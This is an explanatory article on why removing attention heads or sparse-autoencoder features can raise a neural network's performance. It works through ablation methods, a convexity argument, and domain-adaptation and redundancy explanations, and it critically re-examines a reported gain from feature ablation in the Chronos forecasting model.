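# Why removing a learned component can improve a neural network: domain adaptation, redundancy and other explanations

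## What ablation measures, and when removal could help at all

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a trained neural network contributes. They disable the part, run the network on the same inputs as before, and compare the results. Performance usually falls, and they take the size of the fall as a measure of how much the part mattered, but occasionally performance rises.

In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) improved the arithmetic of SmolLM3, a language model with about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), by switching off at most three of its 576 attention heads, small units that move information between positions in a text. With no other change, accuracy on 1,000 arithmetic questions rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. They had chosen the heads using 2,000 different questions, so the gain does not come from fitting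 the choice to the test.

The same search raised accuracy in all twelve reported pairings of model and task, though nine of the gains were between one and three percentage points. Sampling noise could explain some of these small gains, such as SmolLM3's 1.6 points on a programming test (eight problems out of 500), but it could hardly explain a gain of 131 correct answers out of 1,000.

The result is odd because training had already adjusted those heads, along with all the other weights, to reduce the model's error. One would expect training to have shrunk or changed any harmful part.

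### The parts of a network

Most experiments on this question use transformers, the architecture used in current language models and many forecasting models. A transformer turns each piece of its input (a word fragment, or one value in a time series) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream.

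Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) produce the updates. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from various positions in the input, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and adds the result to the stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the neurons. Before each unit, a normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard length. The readout is the later part of the network, which turns this internal activity into a prediction.

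Here, a component is any learned part that a researcher can remove on its own: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, a direction in the weights, or a feature. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that responds to some property of the input, such as an upward trend in a series. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained such autoencoders on the forecasting model Chronos. Each one reconstructs a vector of 1,024 numbers using at most 64 of 8,192 features.

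To remove a feature, the researcher sets its coefficient to zero, adds up the remaining features and puts the sum into the running network in place of the original vector. Even with no feature removed, that sum differs from the original vector by an amount called the reconstruction error. To claim an improvement, the researcher therefore needs to use the unpatched model, in which nothing is replaced, as the baseline.

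### Ways of removing a component

Every ablation replaces a component's output with another value, because later computations in the network use that output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different, randomly drawn input. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* adds a fourth method, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimizes the loss.

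Zeroing is the simplest form of ablation, but zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Because all components share one residual stream, zeroing even an irrelevant one can push later components outside their normal range of activity, which is why *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as the more aggressive choice. Li and Janson distinguish two effects of ablation: deletion, the loss of the information about the input that the component passed to the rest of the network, and spoofing, the false information that the replacement value introduces. Ablation is meant to measure deletion, but in practice it measures a mixture of deletion and spoofing.

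Researchers may remove components individually, or they may use progressive ablation, removing more and more components in a fixed order and measuring performance along the way. The order makes a large difference. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks attention heads by SHAP value, an estimate of how much each head contributes to the outcome. Zeroing a few heads from either end of the ranking raised accuracy, adding up to 271 correct predictions in a model with 15 billion parameters. Past a threshold, performance collapsed. On one task, this happened in a model with three billion parameters after removing 200 heads from the positive end or 100 from the negative end. When heads were removed at random, performance declined gradually. The paper suggests that the early gains come from resolving competition between circuits, but says this needs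 more research.

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives the usual inference from such experiments, that a neuron is causally important for a task if ablating it significantly harms performance on that task. A small drop is weaker evidence that a component does little, because other components may carry the same information and stand in for it (redundancy), or later components may change their behaviour to compensate (self-repair). There is no standard interpretation of a rise in performance.

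Whether ablation can show an improvement depends on how the model is scored. Li and Janson score an ablated model by how closely it reproduces the intact model's outputs, so no ablated model can beat the intact one. They prefer this measure partly because a model may give up some accuracy on one task for the sake of others, in which case part of the model could outscore the whole on that task. Finding improvements requires scoring against the true answers, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

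### Why removal should not lower the training loss

There is a simple argument that removing a component from a well-trained network should not help. Suppose we multiply an attention head's output by a number *a*, so that the head is intact at *a* = 1, removed at *a* = 0, and scaled down in between. Let *L*(*a*) be the expected training loss, which is the quantity training is meant to reduce, averaged over the distribution the training data came from.

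The head's output is the product of some activity and a weight matrix *W*, so multiplying the output by *a* has exactly the same effect as multiplying every entry of *W* by *a*. The factor adds nothing that training could not already do by changing *W*. Methods that adapt models by scaling rely on this. Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, learn a scale for each head and then multiply it into the neighbouring weights, so that the adapted model costs no more to run, and *GAIN* (2026) does the same with scales on the attention output. By the chain rule, the slope of *L* at the intact network is

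*L*′(1) = Σ *W*ᵢⱼ *G*ᵢⱼ,

where *G*ᵢⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight *W*ᵢⱼ. Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, derive the same expression for multipliers that they attach to whole weight matrices. At a training optimum every *G*ᵢⱼ is zero, and so is the slope.

Now suppose that *L* is convex in *a*, which means that the curve never dips below any of its tangents. The tangent at *a* = 1 then gives

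*L*(0) ≥ *L*(1) − *L*′(1) = *L*(1).

Removal cannot lower the expected training loss when the slope is zero. If the slope is not quite zero, the inequality still limits the reduction to at most *L*′(1), which anyone can compute from the weights and gradients.

The same argument applies when ablation replaces the head's output with a constant *k* instead of zero, as in mean and optimal ablation. Scaling the output towards *k* is equivalent to shrinking *W* and shifting the bias, the constant that some networks add to the output. If training also set the bias, the slope is again zero. Resampling averages over many constants, so if no constant beats the intact network, neither does the average. When several heads are scaled together by one factor, the slope is the sum of their separate slopes, which is also zero.

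SAE features are an exception. The autoencoder was never part of the network, and a feature's coefficient depends non-linearly on the network's activations, so in general no change to the weights reproduces the effect of turning the feature down. Training therefore could not set the slope of the loss with respect to the feature's strength to zero, which makes a gain from removing a feature somewhat less surprising than a gain from removing a head.

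In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla used the core of this argument to decide which weights to delete from a network that recognised handwritten digits. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the slope is zero, so they ranked weights using curvature alone. They noted that any small perturbation at such a minimum leaves the error the same or raises it.

### Where an improvement can come from

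The conclusion holds when the measure is the training loss averaged over the training distribution, the network is at an optimum, and the curve is convex. If removing a component appears to improve the network, at least one of these conditions is not met or the measurement is wrong.

The most obvious gap is the difference between test data and training data. The slope is zero only on average, and on individual examples it can be large, and either positive or negative. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) uses this spread, which does not vanish with training, to judge which parts of a network matter. Turning the component down will help on a test set that over-represents the examples with a positive slope.

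Nguyen and colleagues built a small attention model in which this can be worked out by hand. It has three heads and learns two tasks at once. One input variable is irrelevant to task A, so its ideal coefficient is 0 there and, say, 2 on task B. The model has to use the same coefficient for both, and training settles on 1, which leaves a squared error of 1 on each task. If the head that carries this variable is scaled by *a*, the error becomes *a*² on task A and (2 − *a*)² on task B. The average is *a*² − 2*a* + 2, a convex curve with zero slope at *a* = 1, as the argument requires. Removing the head (*a* = 0) doubles the average error from 1 to 2, but the error on task A drops from 1 to 0 while the error on task B rises from 1 to 4.

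This works only if the head carries nothing else useful. Nguyen and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small random weights concentrates each variable in a single head, and that the disputed variable ends up in a different head from the other two with probability 4/9. They do not claim that this mechanism explains the gains in SmolLM3.

The mix of training data is harder to see in larger models. Pretraining combines many kinds of data, called the training domains, and a researcher then tests the ablated network on one kind, the target domain. The target domain may be a small part of the mix, or it may be out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. In implicit domain adaptation, removing components that serve other domains makes the network fit the target domain better, without further training. Mishra proposed this and redundancy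 as possible explanations for why progressive ablation improved some of Chronos's forecasts.

Lee and colleagues come close to measuring the slope on a target task. Their model, LongChat-7B, was built for texts of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), but it found the right number in a text of 31,000 tokens only 32% of the time. Removing single heads raised or lowered accuracy by roughly 20 points. When they turned the harmful heads down by a tenth, to *a* = 0.9, accuracy rose to 56%, so the intact network is far from a flat point on this task. With a learned scale on every head, the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, hardly changed (42.5 before, 42.3 after), as expected if the slopes roughly cancel elsewhere. Lee and colleagues suspect that skewed training data biased the model toward nearby text.

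The metric can also differ from the training loss. Language models learn to assign high probability to the next token, but Nguyen and colleagues counted correct answers, and an answer can change from wrong to right even when the average loss has not improved. Le Cun and colleagues removed the second-to-last layer of an earlier digit-recognition network, and the mean squared error, which was the training loss, rose tenfold on the training set and by half on the test set. Yet the network misclassified fewer of the test digits. In forecasting, Chronos learned to predict which of 4,096 bins a value falls into, but Mishra scored it by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for probabilistic forecasts on which lower is better.

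Training may also have stopped short of an optimum, which seems to be normal in large networks. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the gradient over the full training set, which should approach zero near an optimum. The gradient's size hardly fell for the language model GPT-2, and it rose for an image classifier trained on ImageNet. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that gradients grow over a run for most optimisers, and *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows them more than doubling towards the end for a small language model. These last two results are weaker evidence because a gradient from a single batch of data is mostly noise in this kind of training, as Defazio notes, and can be large even where the average slope is small.

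It matters more which way the slope points. Defazio writes out how the squared length of a set of weights changes in one step of plain gradient descent with weight decay, a standard device that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Defazio sets the slope to zero, which is correct for layers whose output goes straight into a normalisation step. Keep it in, require that the length has settled, and to a good approximation

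*L*′(1) ≈ ½*η*‖*g*‖² − *λ*‖*W*‖²,

where *η* is the learning rate, *λ* the strength of the decay and ‖*g*‖² the average squared length of the batch gradient. Weight decay on its own makes the slope negative: the component is smaller than the loss would favour, and removing it does even more harm. Gradient noise on its own makes the weights too long, the slope turns positive, and turning the component down helps. Velikanov and colleagues found that in language models the two forces settle at a length that depends on *η* and *λ* and not on the data. When they added multipliers that could learn their own scale, the loss improved. That is good evidence that the zero-slope assumption fails in practice. It is not yet evidence that removal helps, because a component that is a little too strong is usually still better than none.

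Surplus copies alone do not make a network worse on its training distribution, so the redundancy explanation also requires such a gap. If five components carry the same signal and their sum overshoots, all five have a positive slope, and training to an optimum would have scaled them down.

Overfitting is another reason the argument fails. Training minimises the loss on a finite sample, and a network with too many weights for its data can fit accidents of that sample. Pruning, the permanent deletion of weights, was a known remedy decades ago. Le Cun and colleagues, who used about 9,300 training digits, listed better generalisation first among the expected benefits. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) gave it as an aim of a successor method. A large language model has less opportunity than these networks to memorise accidents, because it is typically trained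 on most of its pretraining data only once.

Convexity is the assumption with the least support in a deep network. Squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common losses, are convex functions of the network's final outputs (the raw scores, in the case of cross-entropy), so *L* is convex whenever those outputs change linearly with *a*. A head in the last layer comes close to this if only the final normalisation lies between it and the output. A head in an early layer affects the output through every layer above it. Normalisation alone makes the effect nonlinear, because removing a large contribution from the stream makes every remaining contribution larger after rescaling. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) lists, among the assumptions of curvature-based pruning, that the perturbation is small and that the curvature stays constant along its path, but deleting a whole head or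 layer is not a small perturbation.

Experiments confirm that the response to larger changes is far from regular. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes activation plateaus, regions in which a language model barely responds to a change in its internal activity until the change exceeds a size that depends on its direction. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) perturbed the inputs of image encoders and typically found that the response grows faster than proportionally at intermediate sizes and more slowly at large ones. Neither paper measured the training loss. If the loss behaves in the same way, it levels off far from the intact network, which a convex curve rising from its minimum cannot do. For an improvement, the loss would also have to fall below its starting value, which is possible only if training settled in a minimum that only a large change can improve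 on.

Finally, the improvement may not be real. The comparison can be distorted by the replacement value, by a baseline other than the unpatched model, or by selection among many candidates. Nguyen and colleagues tested all 576 heads of SmolLM3 individually, kept the ten best and compared all 175 sets of one, two or three heads among them. With so many comparisons, the best set's score on the questions used to select it will overstate the benefit of removing those heads, even if no head does any harm.

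## The forecasting experiment that prompted the two explanations

Mishra studied which features Chronos relies on and how deep in the network they sit. Removing features made the forecasts far worse at two of the three depths tested. At the third, the last layer of the encoder, removing 64 features seemed to improve the forecasts, and Mishra offered implicit domain adaptation and redundancy as possible reasons. But the published numbers suggest that Chronos with features removed never beat the original model, so there was probably no improvement to explain, though either mechanism could operate in some network.

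### Chronos and the ETT data

Chronos (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) is a language model trained on time series. It divides each series by the average absolute size of its past values, sorts the scaled values into bins of equal width between −15 and 15, and uses the bin numbers as tokens. To make a forecast, the model draws a token at random from its predicted probabilities, appends it to the series, and repeats these steps until the end of the forecast period. Doing this several times gives several possible futures, called sample paths, and their spread represents the model's uncertainty.

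Mishra studied Chronos-T5-Large, which has 710 million parameters. Its encoder processes the past values in 24 layers, and its decoder produces the forecast in another 24. The decoder gets its information about the past through cross-attention heads, which use the encoder's final output. Any damage to the last encoder layer therefore affects all the information the decoder receives about the past values.

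All the ablations used ETT, a benchmark of oil temperatures and related measurements from electrical transformers at two stations in China. ETT counts as out-of-distribution because Chronos did not train on it. Ansari and colleagues list both versions, hourly and 15-minute, among the 27 datasets they kept for evaluation only. But Chronos had trained on plenty of similar data. Nine of its 28 training datasets concern energy, and they include household electricity consumption recorded at the same two intervals. Domain adaptation therefore has less to correct on ETT than it might on a dataset from a less familiar domain, such as the hospital patient counts also used for evaluation.

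The training domains were also partly mixed together. About 60% of the series Chronos trained on were weighted averages of two or three real series, usually from different datasets, and another 10% were synthetic. A network trained on such blends is probably less likely to develop features that are useful in only one domain.

### Removing features from Chronos

Mishra recorded the network's internal activity at six points: the output of encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23 (the count starts at zero, so 23 is the last), the output of decoder blocks 11 and 23, and the cross-attention output in decoder block 11. Each point got its own sparse autoencoder, which works in two steps:

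*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *x* is the original activity vector, *E* and *D* are learned matrices, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. TopK keeps the 64 highest of the 8,192 feature scores and sets the others to zero. *D* then turns the remaining scores into the reconstruction *x̂*. Because TopK fixes the number of active features, training only has to make *x̂* resemble *x*. Training ran for 50,000 steps on activity from about 100,000 time-series windows.

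To find out what the features respond to, Mishra ran the network on synthetic series with known properties, such as trends, seasonal cycles and sudden jumps, and matched each feature to the property it correlated with best. At encoder block 23, 59.8% of the features received a label, most often seasonality. The share was 25.8% at block 11, where upward jumps dominated, and 4.9% at block 5.

The ablations cover only the three encoder blocks. In single-feature ablation, Mishra removed one feature at a time from the reconstruction and recorded the change in CRPS:

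ΔCRPS = CRPS(ablated) − CRPS(original).

For progressive ablation, Mishra ranked the features by what the paper calls their decoder-norm contribution, presumably the length of the vector that a feature adds to the reconstruction. Mishra took measurements after removing 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 features. These experiments used 256 windows of ETT data, with 64-step forecasts and four sample paths per forecast. A larger run, at block 23 only, used 1,024 windows and eight sample paths per forecast, and removed up to 200 features.

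CRPS compares a whole set of sample paths with the value that actually occurred. For a single time step it equals

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|,

where *y* is the true value, *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E denotes an average. Suppose that four sample paths predict temperatures of 8, 10, 12 and 14 degrees for an hour in which the temperature turns out to be 10. Their average distance from the truth is 2. The average distance between two draws, counting all 16 ordered pairs, is 2.5, so the CRPS is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. Had all four paths predicted 12 degrees, the average distance from the truth would still be 2, but with no spread to subtract the CRPS would be 2. The measure thus penalises confident errors more than hedged ones. It has the same units as the data, and for a forecast without any spread it is simply the absolute error.

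### Results

Every one of the 392 single-feature ablations raised CRPS. The progressive ablations gave very different results at different depths.

| | Block 5 | Block 11 | Block 23 | Block 23, larger run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features tested singly | 64 | 64 | 64 | 200 |
| Median rise in CRPS | 0.95 | 1.26 | 2.98 | 2.37 |
| Largest rise | 26.32 | 38.61 | 11.65 | 2.44 |
| Standard deviation of the rises | 5.12 | 6.95 | 2.07 | 0.03 |
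| CRPS at the start of progressive ablation | 7.05 | 2.61 | 3.62 | 3.59 |
| CRPS at the end | 21.54 | 25.32 | 2.73 | 3.58 |

At blocks 5 and 11, removing a single feature usually raised the error only slightly, but for a few features the increase was large. The largest increase in CRPS was 38.61, from removing feature 4616 at block 11. Removing 64 features together tripled the error at block 5 and multiplied it almost tenfold at block 11, but at block 23 it reduced the error by 0.89, or about a quarter.

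Mishra called this fall paradoxical and offered two explanations. The first is that the final encoder layer may contain features that help Chronos generalise across its diverse pretraining domains but are "suboptimal for ETT specifically", so that removing them "functions as implicit domain adaptation". The second is based on the share of features that are active, which is 54.0% at block 23, compared with 23.3% at block 11 and 4.8% at block 5. Mishra considers this consistent with "representational redundancy that mildly degrades the cross-attention signal".

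The only evidence for domain adaptation is that the training data were diverse. If the removed features serve other domains, removing them should make forecasts in those domains worse, but Mishra tested the ablated network on ETT alone. The order of removal also did not depend on domain. TopK already sets a feature to zero wherever it is not among the 64 strongest, so removing it can change an ETT forecast only if it is active on ETT data. For domain adaptation to explain the improvement, features shaped by other domains must therefore also be active on transformer temperatures and make the decoder's output less accurate.

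The share of active features is weak evidence of redundancy. A layer may use many features because they repeat the same information or because they represent many different things. Block 23 also had the widest range of labels, which is consistent with the second possibility. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* reports redundant components in the intermediate layers of several models, but showing redundancy at block 23 would require evidence that different features there carry the same information.

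Because every single-feature removal raised CRPS, Mishra also concludes that the lost information "cannot be recovered from the remaining features". This contradicts redundancy, since removing one of several features that carry the same signal should do little harm. Some features could be redundant and others irreplaceable, but Mishra applies the conclusion to every feature tested, including the 200 in the larger run at block 23.

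### Whether there was an improvement

The larger run used four times as many windows and twice as many sample paths, and it removed three times as many features. CRPS fell from 3.59 to 3.58, an improvement of 0.01, compared with 0.89 in the earlier run. This shows only that removing these features did not make the forecasts worse, although Mishra writes that it "confirms" the earlier result.

Random variation could easily account for the difference. The effects of removing single features at block 23 had a standard deviation of 2.07 in the small run and 0.03 in the larger run. If the features really differ as little as the larger run indicates, nearly all the variation in the small run was noise, and a change of 0.89 between two measurements is well within that noise. However, the extra windows and sample paths cannot explain the whole reduction in spread. Eight times as much data should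 reduce random error by a factor of about 2.8, but the standard deviation fell by a factor of about 70. The two runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in whether they reused the same random seed for each forecast. Mishra describes the small configuration as "directional but statistically limited".

The gain is also surprisingly large for an intervention that used no information about ETT. On a scaled error measure that approximates CRPS, Ansari and colleagues reported 0.068 for Chronos-T5-Large on the 15-minute ETT data and 0.073 on the hourly data. The best of the models they compared, which had trained on ETT itself, scored 0.051 and 0.071. Training a specialised model reduced the error by 25% on the 15-minute data and 3% on the hourly data. Deleting 64 features in order of vector length would have achieved about the larger of these reductions. This comparison is rough because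 their forecasts covered 24 steps instead of 64.

The larger run contains a more serious problem. All 200 features cost almost the same to remove: the average rise in CRPS was 2.37, and the largest was 2.44. Two hundred different features are unlikely to be equally important. A more natural reading is that the rise comes from something all 200 measurements have in common, and each of them replaced the network's original activity with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. In symbols, the rise for feature *j* would be

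ΔCRPS*ⱼ* = *r* + *dⱼ*,

where *r* is the fixed cost of inserting the autoencoder and *dⱼ* is the effect of the feature itself. With *r* near 2.37 and every *dⱼ* near zero, the numbers make sense.

Progressive ablation supports the same conclusion. Its first score, with one feature removed, and its last, with 200 removed, differ by only 0.01. If the loss of a feature really caused the rise of 2.37, removing 200 features would harm the forecast no more than removing one. That could happen if the forecast depended on all 200 at once and failed completely without any one of them, but at most 64 features are active at a time.

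This allows an estimate of the score that Mishra did not report, the CRPS of the unpatched model. With one feature removed, the network scored 3.59, which should be about 2.37 above the original:

3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22.

If that is right, inserting the autoencoder at block 23 roughly tripled the forecast error before feature removal had any noticeable effect. The supposedly improved score of 2.73 would still be more than twice the original model's error. The same subtraction is less reliable with the small run's figures, because it has to use the median increase in error instead of the increase for the feature removed first. It gives 0.64 at block 23 and 1.35 at block 11, both far below 2.73.

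This inference depends on what "original" means in the definition of ΔCRPS. The paper does not specify whether it means the unpatched model or the network with the autoencoder inserted and no feature removed. The second meaning would put the full-reconstruction score at about 1.22, but each of the 200 features would then have to account for 2.37 on its own, with the consequence already described. A constant difference could also arise if the original model had been scored with other settings, such as a different number of sample paths, and the subtraction would then give the wrong baseline.

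A weaker conclusion holds even without a fixed penalty: these figures do not support the idea that the ablated network was better than the original. This assumes only that "original" means the unpatched model and that each block was tested on the same windows. Each single removal in the small run scored worse than the original. The first step of progressive ablation at block 11 is a single removal and scored 2.61, so the original must have scored below 2.61. The best result at block 23 was 2.73. Sampling noise could reverse so narrow a comparison.

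At blocks 11 and 5, removing more features also seems to have reduced the error, but not below that of the intact network. Removing feature 4616 alone at block 11 raised CRPS by 38.61, so the score was at least that high, yet it was only 25.32 with 64 features removed. Mishra chose the features for both protocols by the same ranking, so the 64 very probably include feature 4616. If so, removing the other 63 as well reduced the error by more than 13. Block 5 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with 26.32 for the most damaging single feature and 21.54 for all 64. When one intervention has badly disturbed a network, another may partly offset it and still leave the network much worse than it was originally.

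The curve at block 23 can be nearly flat even without harmful or redundant features. If 54.0% of the dictionary is in use, that is about 4,400 features, of which only 64 are active at each position in the series. The average feature in use is then active at 1.4% of positions, and deleting 200 of them removes about three of the 64 active at each position. At block 5 only about 390 features are in use, so deleting 64 of them would remove about ten of the active ones. These figures assume that the deleted features are active as often as the average feature in use, but the paper does not report how often they are active. The same calculation for block 11 gives about two, so it cannot account for the tenfold rise in error there. At that depth a few features matter much more than the rest, and a fixed increase in error does not explain their effects.

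### Other forecasting models and missing measurements

Inserting an autoencoder does not always raise the error this much. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) inserted autoencoders into small versions of PatchTST, a transformer that trains separately on each forecasting dataset. Replacing the neuron activity in the model's one MLP with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the mean squared error on ETT by at most 1%. On one of the four ETT datasets, the error fell by between 0.3% and 1% at three of the four forecast lengths, although no feature had been removed. Yıldırım attributes such changes to mild denoising. Because inserting the autoencoder can itself lower the error, an experiment on feature removal should report the score with the autoencoder inserted and no features removed.

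*TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) uses that score as its baseline. It defines a feature's effect as the forecast error without the feature minus the error with the complete reconstruction, so any constant error added by the reconstruction cancels out. It also measures how much the reconstruction alone changes PatchTST's forecasts on three ETT datasets, with each autoencoder trained three times from different random starting points. For TopK autoencoders, the normalised error between the original and reconstructed forecasts was between 0.5% and 1.1%. A gain over the baseline may not be an improvement on the unpatched model, because it may only recover part of the accuracy lost through reconstruction.

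Neither study is a close match for Chronos. Yıldırım replaced the activity inside one MLP, and the residual stream carried the rest of the information past it unchanged. Mishra replaced the whole stream at the point where it passes from the encoder to the decoder. Liu and Xie's TopK autoencoders kept about 220 to 265 of 2,048 features active, while Mishra's kept 64 of 8,192. A larger loss in Chronos is therefore plausible. *TimeSAE*, which applies sparse autoencoders to the residual stream of another large forecasting model, MOMENT, reports that they reproduce 79% of the variance in the activity. How much the missing 21% harms a forecast depends on what it contains, a problem that affects autoencoder experiments in general.

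Mishra does not report the CRPS of the unpatched model or the CRPS with the autoencoder inserted and all features present. Comparing the two on the same windows would show whether the inference about the baseline is right. Mishra also omits the reconstruction error and does not state which ETT series the windows came from, how their values were scaled, or whether the autoencoders had trained on ETT data. An autoencoder trained on other series could reconstruct ETT activity poorly, which would add a fixed amount to the CRPS.

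Knowing the scale of the data would allow another check. The error measure in Ansari and colleagues' tables is approximately CRPS divided by the average absolute value of the series, and the intact model scored about 0.07 on ETT. To match that score, the average absolute value in the test windows would have to be about 17 for a CRPS of 1.2, or about 50 for a CRPS of 3.6. Both averages would be lower if the forecasts covered 64 steps, because these should have somewhat larger errors than the 24-step forecasts used for the published score.

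Mishra's paper doesn't link to any code. Its record at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same abstract, including the sentence about paradoxical improvement. No corrected version or independent replication appears to have followed by December 2026. Yıldırım cites the study as concurrent work but does not repeat the experiment. In *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026) studied features in Chronos-2, a later model, and report that these features match coherent temporal patterns. Their abstract doesn't mention any gain from removing features.

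## Features that serve other training domains

The Chronos figures probably do not show an improvement, but Nguyen and colleagues' two-task example showed that implicit domain adaptation is easy to produce in a simple model. Training a linear model on several domains forces the same kind of compromise, and analyzing that model gives a general rule for when removing a component helps.

### When removing a feature helps

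Suppose a model predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of features. In every domain the features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, but the best weight for a feature differs between domains. Let *b*ᵢ be the best weight for one feature in domain *i*, *v*ᵢ the feature's variance there, and *p*ᵢ the domain's share of the training data.

If the model uses a weight *w* instead of *b*ᵢ, its squared error in domain *i* is higher by *v*ᵢ(*w* − *b*ᵢ)², the excess error. Because the features are uncorrelated, training can settle each weight separately. For this feature it minimises Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*w* − *b*ᵢ)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

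*w* = Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

The pooled weight is therefore an average of the domains' best weights. A domain counts for more if it has more data or if the feature varies more within it.

Removing the feature sets its weight to zero. In a target domain *t*, the excess error changes from *v*ₜ(*w* − *b*ₜ)² to *v*ₜ*b*ₜ², a difference of

*v*ₜ*b*ₜ² − *v*ₜ(*w* − *b*ₜ)² = *v*ₜ*w*(2*b*ₜ − *w*).

For a positive pooled weight *w*, removal helps exactly when the target's own best weight *b*ₜ is less than *w*/2, because zero is then closer to *b*ₜ than *w* is.

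If the feature has a variance of 1 in each of three equally sized domains, and its best weights in them are 1.2, 1.2 and 0, the pooled weight is 0.8.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Excess error with the feature | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Excess error without it | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0 | 0.96 |

Removing the feature eliminates all but unavoidable error in the third domain, but makes the model nine times worse in the other two. The average excess error over the training data rises by 0.64. In general it rises by *w*² Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, which is never negative, as expected at a training optimum. Any gain on the target therefore comes with harm in other training domains, and tests across domains can check for that harm.

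The factor *v*ₜ is zero for a feature that is inactive on the target data, so, as with Chronos, only features that are active on that data can explain a gain. These features must also be misleading on the target data, like a background that predicts the label in most training photographs but not in the target photographs.

Rare domains are most at risk from features that serve other domains, because they have little influence on the pooled weight. If a feature's best weight is 0 in a domain that makes up 1% of the data and 1 everywhere else, the pooled weight is 0.99, and removing the feature would eliminate nearly all of the error it causes in the rare domain. An out-of-distribution target has no influence on the weight.

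Removal is also a crude correction, since multiplying the weight by *b*ₜ/*w* would eliminate the excess error completely. If the target's best weight is 0.6 and the pooled weight is 0.8, reducing the weight by a quarter brings the excess error from 0.04 to zero, but removing the feature raises it to 0.36. Tests that only remove components will miss such cases.

The effects of removing uncorrelated features add up. Removing a group chosen without looking at the target data therefore helps only if the features' best weights for the target are, on a weighted average, less than half their pooled weights. This condition is hard to meet for the 64 features Mishra removed from Chronos, given how much of the training data resembled ETT.

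Unlike a linear model, a transformer can avoid the compromise between domains if the input shows which domain it comes from, because later layers can learn to use a feature in one domain and ignore it in another. Removing a feature should therefore help most where the network cannot distinguish the domains, or would need more context than it has to do so.

### A layer that stores a generic answer

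Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, built a task that forces a small transformer into this kind of compromise. It is the clearest case available because they knew exactly what the training data contained and which layer had learned the unwanted part.

Each training sequence contains 256 tokens, mostly characters generated with the letter statistics of a Shakespeare text. For every sequence, the researchers draw a correct answer at random from the 65 characters. Whenever one particular character, the trigger, appears, the next token is this answer half the time and otherwise a noise token that is the same in all sequences. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token.

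The model has to look back at what followed earlier triggers to find the answer, but it only needs to recognise the trigger to predict the noise token. Nothing in the sequence indicates which of the two will come next, so the best possible model gives each a probability of one half.

The trained model had two layers, each with attention and an MLP (feed-forward layer), and it predicted the noise token about half the time. Chen and colleagues found that, on sequences without noise, removing the second layer's MLP raised the probability of the correct token to about 0.98.

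On the training distribution, the same change would raise the loss from about 0.69 (the negative logarithm of one half) to at least 1.97, because the ablated model assigns at most 2% probability to a token that occurs half the time. On the clean sequences, the loss falls from about 0.69 to about 0.02. The three-domain example shows the same pattern, with domains instead of noisy and clean continuations.

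Why does training store the noise token in the MLP? Chen and colleagues answered this for a simplified model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, both starting from zero. They calculated how strongly each layer favours the noise token after a single step of gradient descent. With *N* ordinary tokens, a noise rate *α*, and learning rates *η*₁ for the feed-forward layer and *η*₂ for the attention layer, the noise token's lead over every other token is approximately

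- *η*₁*α* from the feed-forward layer
- *η*₂*α*/*N* from the attention layer.

At equal learning rates, the feed-forward layer learns the association *N* times faster than the attention layer. Its input at the final position is always the trigger, so all sequences that end in noise change its weights in the same direction. The attention layer starts by averaging over the whole sequence, which spreads the same correction over all the tokens in it. It also needs a number of training sequences proportional to *N* before the signal stands out from random variation, whereas the feed-forward layer needs only a few.

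Once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise, there is less to gain from the attention layer predicting it too. Chen and colleagues proved, for the simplified model with unlimited data, that the next gradient step directs attention to tokens that follow a trigger, and more to correct answers than to noise. The full two-layer model behaved the same way. It learned to predict noise within a few steps, learned to look up the answer more slowly, and ended with attention concentrated on the correct tokens. Because the two skills are in different layers, deleting the layer that holds one leaves the other intact.

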